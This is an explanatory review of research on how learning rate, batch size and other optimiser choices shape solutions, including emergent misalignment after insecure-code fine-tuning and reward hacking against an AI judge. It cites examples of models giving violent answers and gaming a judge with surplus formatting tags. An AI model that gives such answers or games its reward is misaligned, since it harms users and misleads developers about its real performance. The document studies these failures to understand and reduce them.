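In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on secure code and another on insecure code, then asked both to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The secure-code copy wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy wrote that it would track the person down and confront them with a gun. Because any fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training, Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code copy scores significantly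 worse than its secure-code copy.

Only two of 12 open models showed this misalignment in both of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the original rate of 20 per cent misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards, and the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 per cent. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some checkpoints from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer.

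Superficial properties of the data can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They studied one model and mainly one data set, so the result calls for caution but does not show that the phenomenon is unreal.

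### A narrow solution and a general one

A model can fit insecure code in at least two ways. It can learn only to write bad code, or it can learn to be harmful in general, which produces bad code as a special case. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), found the general solution much easier to reach, using measures of efficiency and stability. Extra regularisation can suppress the general solution, but *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the misalignment generalises again after a little training without it.

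This resembles a preference for flat regions, because a solution that still works after small changes to its weights lies in a flat part of the loss landscape. The model's return to the general solution also suggests that the ordinary loss favours that solution and that only the added constraint kept the model from it.

However, none of this shows that temperature is the cause. In the earlier two-valley calculation, the preference for the wider of two equally deep valleys was the same at every temperature. Efficiency is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require noise. If a small change to the weights achieves the general solution, gradient descent may reach it first because it is close to the starting point. And if the narrow solution is not a minimum of the ordinary loss, training would leave it even with full batches. To test the role of temperature, researchers would have to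 vary η/B, train to the same loss, and count how many runs end at each solution.

### Lower rates and shorter runs

Schreiber and Goldstein did vary the learning rate. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default rate, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance but lost 76.5 per cent of its misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. (The exact percentage is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives a gap equivalent to 1.34 points for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same benchmark, which would make the reduction 58 per cent.)

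This looks like a different solution at nearly equal performance, but the model in the slower run may only have moved a short way along the same path as the default run. With the same number of steps and the same schedule, the learning rates in the slower run add up to only 3 per cent of the default total. OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no intermediate checkpoints, so the experimenters couldn't compare the two models at equal training loss.

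Early stopping had a similar effect in open models, which supports this simpler explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein trained these models on 5,400 code examples for about 40 steps. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. The table covers every run that ended in misalignment.

| Model | Last safe step | Share of task learned by then |
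|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

An early-stopped model lies on the same training path as the fully trained one, so early stopping clearly means training less. The task score, which measures how insecure the model's code is, levels off early. In the second DeepSeek run, the last 32 steps did not raise this score but made the model misaligned. Equal task scores are therefore a poor guide to whether two models have trained equally far.

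A checkpoint that passes this test may not be fully safe either. When Schreiber and Goldstein instructed the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious, evil or insecure, 43 to 48 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 per cent for the copy trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have hidden the misalignment in this model more than prevented it. But in DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped copy behaved much more like the secure one.

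Early stopping also failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after only 39 per cent of the total drop in training loss, and none reached 90 per cent of that drop while still safe. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is so close in meaning to general harmfulness that a model learns both together. But they measured progress by training loss here and by task score for code, which may explain part of the difference between the results.

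They also suggest that a lower learning rate might lead to a narrower solution when a model learns the task and the broader behaviour together. The learning rate would then be selecting the solution, but they did not test this. One test would be to train GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate for about 33 times as many steps. If the model became as misaligned as it does at the default rate, the lower rate would have only slowed training.

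### Matching how much the models learned

Zhang and colleagues looked for runs that had learned the task equally well but differed in alignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps with several learning rate schedules. Some lowered the rate to a low value along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and with 5, 30 or 80 warm-up steps. Others were cyclic, raising and lowering the rate repeatedly.

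Runs with a lower training loss were generally more misaligned. To find exceptions, the researchers compared every pair of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. They called the largest difference in score among these pairs the Max Score Difference. For example, if run A has a loss of 1.00 and a score of 70, and run B has a loss of 1.05 and a score of 66, the difference for that pair is 4. A large Max Score Difference would suggest that some schedule had produced a solution that fits the data well with less broad harm.

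The largest difference was 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions, about 4 points with 200 general questions, and 1.5 to 2.1 points with 320 questions about harmfulness. Going from 24 to 320 questions should shrink chance variation by a factor of about 3.7. The differences shrank by more than that, so the apparent exceptions were probably mostly noise. On the 320 harmfulness questions, training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with one alignment score and 0.75 with another.

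This is the most direct evidence that the learning rate schedule affects emergent misalignment mainly through how much the model learns. But the Max Score Difference only counts pairs in which the better-aligned run has the lower loss, so it can exclude useful exceptions, such as a run that scores 30 points better than another with a loss only 0.001 higher.

The experiment is also narrow. It used one model and one data set, and the paper shows training curves for only two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00003. All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. This restricts which solutions training can reach, so schedules might matter more when all the weights can change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they may not have found meaningfully different minima.

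In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more models and settings. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or excessively flattering answers. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, number of epochs, amount of data and size of the LoRA correction, and in some runs they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They compared how often each model gave such answers inside and outside the training domain.

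The two rates followed a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate to the matching position on a bell curve, so that 16, 50 and 84 per cent become about −1, 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, raising the rate of unsafe medical advice from 50 to 84 per cent might raise the rate of unsafe advice about home repairs from 16 to 31 per cent. For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line covering all five models and all their settings explained at least 90 per cent of the variation.

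Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along this line. These changes reduced harm outside the domain by reducing what the model learned inside it. One model departed from the pattern for one pair of domains, with a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The comparison also matches models by behaviour, not loss. Still, it covers both batch size and learning rate, and neither seems to let a model learn the narrow task without the broader harm.

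Training only some of the layers did change the line. In all ten pairs of domains, the slope for unsafe answers was lower when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. So once models had learned the task well, those with the last three layers updated gave fewer unsafe answers outside the training domain for the same rate of unsafe answers inside it. This means the models reached different solutions, not just different amounts of training, so the method can detect such differences. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

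### Forgetting at equal loss

The learning rate does seem to select between solutions when the outcome measured is general ability rather than alignment. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports on four models with a billion weights each, fine-tuned on conversations at a range of constant learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their hidden activations had moved further from those of the original model. Because the losses were equal, less learning does not explain the higher scores of models trained at lower rates.

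The study explains this by measuring how hidden activity and loss change along each step. The change in hidden activity grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each extra bit of length lowers the loss by less. For example, if a step of length s lowers the loss by s − ½s², a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The longer step changes the hidden activity five times as much but lowers the loss only 2.8 times as much. Reaching a given loss with long steps therefore changes the hidden activity more. This mechanism depends on the learning rate itself and doesn't require gradient noise.

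A diagonal linear network, the model from the earlier section on simpler functions, showed the same pattern. The researchers started it with features from one task and trained it on another that shared only some of them. It fitted the new data almost perfectly at both small and large learning rates, but at the large rate it lost many of the old features that the new task did not need.

If a model can also forget its safety training, a high learning rate might erode that training in the same way. This would conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Mukherjee and colleagues, unless the effect is small across the learning rates they tried or forgetting contributes little to emergent misalignment. No experiment here tests these possibilities.

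Lower learning rates don't always preserve more of a model's other abilities when performance on the new task is equal. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) describes a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions on the opening parts of the student's answers. The paper compares checkpoints with similar accuracy on competition mathematics, taken after 10 steps at rates of 0.00005 and 0.00002 and after 50 steps at 0.000005. The checkpoints trained at the higher rates did no worse on other subjects. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tested a small fixed rate that earlier work had recommended to reduce forgetting. That rate severely hurt learning of the new task, so a model trained with it may remember more mainly because it learned less.

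### Flatness and reward hacking

Researchers can also push a model towards flat regions directly and see whether its behaviour improves. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) did this for fine-tuning on harmless data, which can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. An adaptive form of SAM, the flatness-seeking method described earlier, greatly reduced this damage when the training set was small, but no longer helped with 5,000 examples. Seeking flatness may therefore have delayed the damage without leading to a lasting safe solution.

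The results are more encouraging for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what developers want, so the model can learn to raise it without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model fooled an AI judge of mathematics answers by adding surplus brackets and formatting tags.

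Their theory links flat optima to accurate scores. Suppose that true quality changes only slightly between two similar answers, by at most a. If the proxy scores of two such answers differ by more than K, and K is larger than a, the proxy must be wrong about at least part of the difference. If P is the share of answer pairs with this problem, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

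2(σ(K) − σ(a))² P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one answer. With K = 2 and a = 0.5, the proxy gives one answer at least an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, when the true chance is at most 62 per cent. At a flat optimum, small changes to the weights, and so to the answers, barely change the score, which limits how common such pairs can be.

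Ackermann and colleagues penalised the squared length of the gradient to find flat optima. Barrett and Dherin found that gradient descent implicitly applies the same penalty because its steps are finite, but the explicit penalty's strength doesn't depend on the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems after training with either a rule that checks each answer or an AI judge.

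| Training | 0.5 billion weights, rule | 0.5 billion weights, judge | 1.5 billion weights, rule | 1.5 billion weights, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty helped most where the model could exploit the judge. The benefit probably doesn't come from training less, because the runs with this penalty used a higher learning rate than the others and improved more on the real task. The different learning rates complicate the comparison, although the researchers tried both rates with the gradient penalty and with no penalty.

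In a related experiment, Ackermann and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to summarise posts. Both penalised the model for moving away from a reference model. One kept the original model as the reference, and the other replaced the reference with the current model every 200 steps. The researchers chose the penalty strengths so that, in theory, both methods would have about the same optimum after 1,200 steps. At that point the two models had similar proxy scores, but the one trained with the changing reference scored much higher on a separate, more reliable measure. Within each 200-step stage, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's errors had all fallen by the time the proxy score levelled off.

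This is good evidence that two models can reach similar scores on the training objective and differ in how well they do what developers want. However, the difference came from changing the reference model, not the learning rate or batch size. The theory also treats answers as points in a continuous space, while language models choose separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could have a flat optimum that is wrong. A gradient penalty might then lead the model into reward hacking, which developers could not detect from the small gradient.

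## How much of the selection is due to the optimiser at all?

Learning rate and batch size can affect which solution a run reaches and still account for only a small part of the selection. On a rival view, the architecture and the data mostly determine the solution. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a network's weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit every training example. If nearly all of these networks compute similar functions, almost any optimiser that fits the data will find one of those functions, and its settings will have little effect on the result.

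According to one version of this view, the volume hypothesis, weights that fit the training data and generalise well fill a much larger volume than weights that fit it but generalise badly.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD finds a function with the probability that random sampling finds it. They trained a million copies of a network with two hidden layers to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each copy started from different random weights and stopped at the first epoch without training errors. They defined a function as the labels a network gives to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions, and counted how often each one appeared.

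Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers had to calculate the other probability indirectly. For a function f that fits the training set S, it is

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs for networks that fit the training labels. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution and converted each output to a label.

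The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of each sample. Their probabilities in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training set has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling.

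The optimiser's settings had a smaller effect. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13 per cent at a batch size of 32 to 2.20 per cent at 128 and 2.67 per cent at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent and gave the most common functions nearly the same probabilities as at a batch size of 128. So in this case, raising the learning rate and batch size together preserved much of the distribution over functions as well as the accuracy. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches lowered the test error.

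Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main reason why networks generalise at all, though tuning it can help them generalise better. Their evidence has several weak points:

- The calculation assumes infinite width, and cross-entropy loss requires a further approximation.
- Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list of labels was roughly a product of the probabilities for single images. The match across hundreds of functions may therefore mostly mean that both methods find the same few images difficult.
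- The match depends on clean data. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, trained networks had an average error of 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for random sampling. The functions found by both methods made up only 24 per cent of the trained networks.

### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by guessing weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly. The training sets had to be tiny, because a network that labelled two classes at random would get 16 images right once in 65,536 tries and 32 images right once in 4.3 billion. The guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD, even though LeNet can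 fit such a small training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

This comparison matched networks by training loss, after rescaling their weights to a standard size. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the SGD runs had also started from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained LeNet on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6 per cent test accuracy, close to the 82.8 per cent of guessed networks. From conventional starting weights,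 it reached 96.3 per cent. When they started SGD from guessed networks, it improved almost all of them.

Further experiments varied the architecture. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and no better with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. SGD clearly did some of the selecting here. However, the experiments used a batch size of 2 throughout, and they show an advantage of gradient training over guessing, not an effect of learning rate or batch size.

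Theoretical results suggest that how much the optimiser matters depends on the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study networks that reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements. They compare gradient descent with guessing, which means drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data. For activation functions such as tanh, they prove that guessing ends up no better than ignoring the training data as the network becomes wider, and that gradient descent does well in some of these cases. But for linear networks with normalised weights, they prove that guessing becomes perfect as depth increases.

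Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random guessing can generalise in ReLU networks if a much smaller network explains the data. A large network can imitate a small one in a huge number of ways, for example by giving its spare hidden units almost any incoming weights and nearly zero outgoing ones. These imitations fill far more of weight space than the solutions that generalise badly. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most about

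wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has at least nine million weights. The bound is therefore uninformative for small training sets, and it also gets worse with width.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with 16 images, while Mingard and colleagues found almost none with 10,000.

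### Training without noise

Gradient noise could be unnecessary even if the optimiser matters. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch (*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, 2021). They changed the training procedure step by step until it performed as well as SGD.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
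| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping limits the length of the gradient, which prevents very long steps when training becomes unstable. Longer training and clipping together closed about nine tenths of the gap in error between full-batch training and SGD, so most of SGD's apparent advantage came from optimising the loss better. After clipping, the full-batch runs had about the same training loss as SGD, but their error was still about two percentage points higher, and only this remaining difference looks like a choice between solutions at equal loss.

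The penalty that closed the gap is an explicit copy of the term in SGD's modified loss, described earlier, that penalises steep gradients on individual batches. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of 32 images. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary SGD made little difference, which suggests that SGD already has this effect. The noise can therefore be replaced, but it may still affect which solution SGD reaches, because the penalty works by imitating the noise's effect.

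These runs still altered the training images at random. To remove this last source of randomness, the researchers made ten fixed altered versions of the data set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD. As in most such comparisons, they measured accuracy but not whether the networks had learned the same function.

### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

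Pascanu and colleagues take the opposite position to the volume hypothesis. They argue that an optimiser restricts which functions a network can reach in practice, so researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with desired properties. Designing the optimiser this way matters most for large pretrained models, whose architecture developers can no longer easily change.

Pascanu and colleagues' main example is Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes in different weights interact. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights and is 1 too low. If each weight is adjusted without regard to the other, both rise by 1 and the output ends up 1 too high. A method that accounts for the interaction raises each weight by ½. They argue that avoiding such wasted movement leaves more of the network free for later tasks.

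In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions. In another experiment, networks learned the ten digits two at a time. Accuracy on earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

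These examples show that the type of optimiser can change what a network retains, even with the same architecture and data. They are small, and the researchers present them more as thought experiments than as proof. A lower learning rate did not reduce forgetting, which also suggests that the choice of optimiser can matter even when its settings don't.

### Forgetting the starting weights

If architecture and random starting weights determine most of the outcome, their influence must persist through training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by multiplying the starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by different factors. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and measured the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these factors.

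At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, SGD reached 85.0 per cent accuracy from the smallest starting weights and 58.6 per cent from the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5 per cent in both cases. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

SGD forgot its starting scale faster at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes:

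| Batch size | Learning rate | η/B, relative to first row | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 8 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 80 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 800 | 4.5 |

Runs with similar ratios of learning rate to batch size had similar spreads. Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the sum of η² over all steps, divided by B. For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps is proportional to 1/B, so this quantity is proportional to (η/B)². Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raises the quantity only about as much as a fourfold increase in η/B would, which may be why longer training hardly reduced the spread.

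With a well-tuned recipe that included a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the spread across starting scales fell to zero. Starting scale therefore matters little when training is well tuned, but only because the training procedure removes its effect.

The networks used batch normalisation, so larger starting weights also lowered the effective learning rate. This may explain some of the apparent lasting effect of the starting point.

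### Average accuracy and rare inputs

A second-order effect on average accuracy can be a large effect on particular inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and one network gets all of these right while another gets them all wrong. If the two networks agree on all other inputs, their average accuracies differ by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as repeated SGD runs varied in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues. A random test set of 100 images, the size Mingard and colleagues used, would contain no such input about 90 per cent of the time.

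Probabilities that agree within a factor of ten can also differ enough to matter in practice. If a function that fails on the unusual inputs appears in 1 per cent of runs at one setting and 10 per cent at another, the two probabilities look close on a scale that covers 30 orders of magnitude. But a developer who trains one network is ten times as likely to get that function at the second setting.

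In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly an Adam-like optimiser adjusts each weight's step to the size of its past gradients. On CIFAR-100, stronger adjustment lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, and it changed which images were hardest. The learning rate mattered less. In their synthetic tasks, most of its effect disappeared when they compared runs at equal training loss.

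Yet in the Colored MNIST experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, the learning rate greatly changed accuracy on images with uninformative colours, even among networks with perfect training accuracy. Mingard and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues tested on images from the same source as their training images, so their results don't show how randomly sampled networks would behave when colour is uninformative. The architecture and data would explain the preference for colour if randomly sampled networks relied on it as often as trained networks did at every learning rate. If the two matched at only some learning rates, the optimiser's settings would have to explain the difference at the others.
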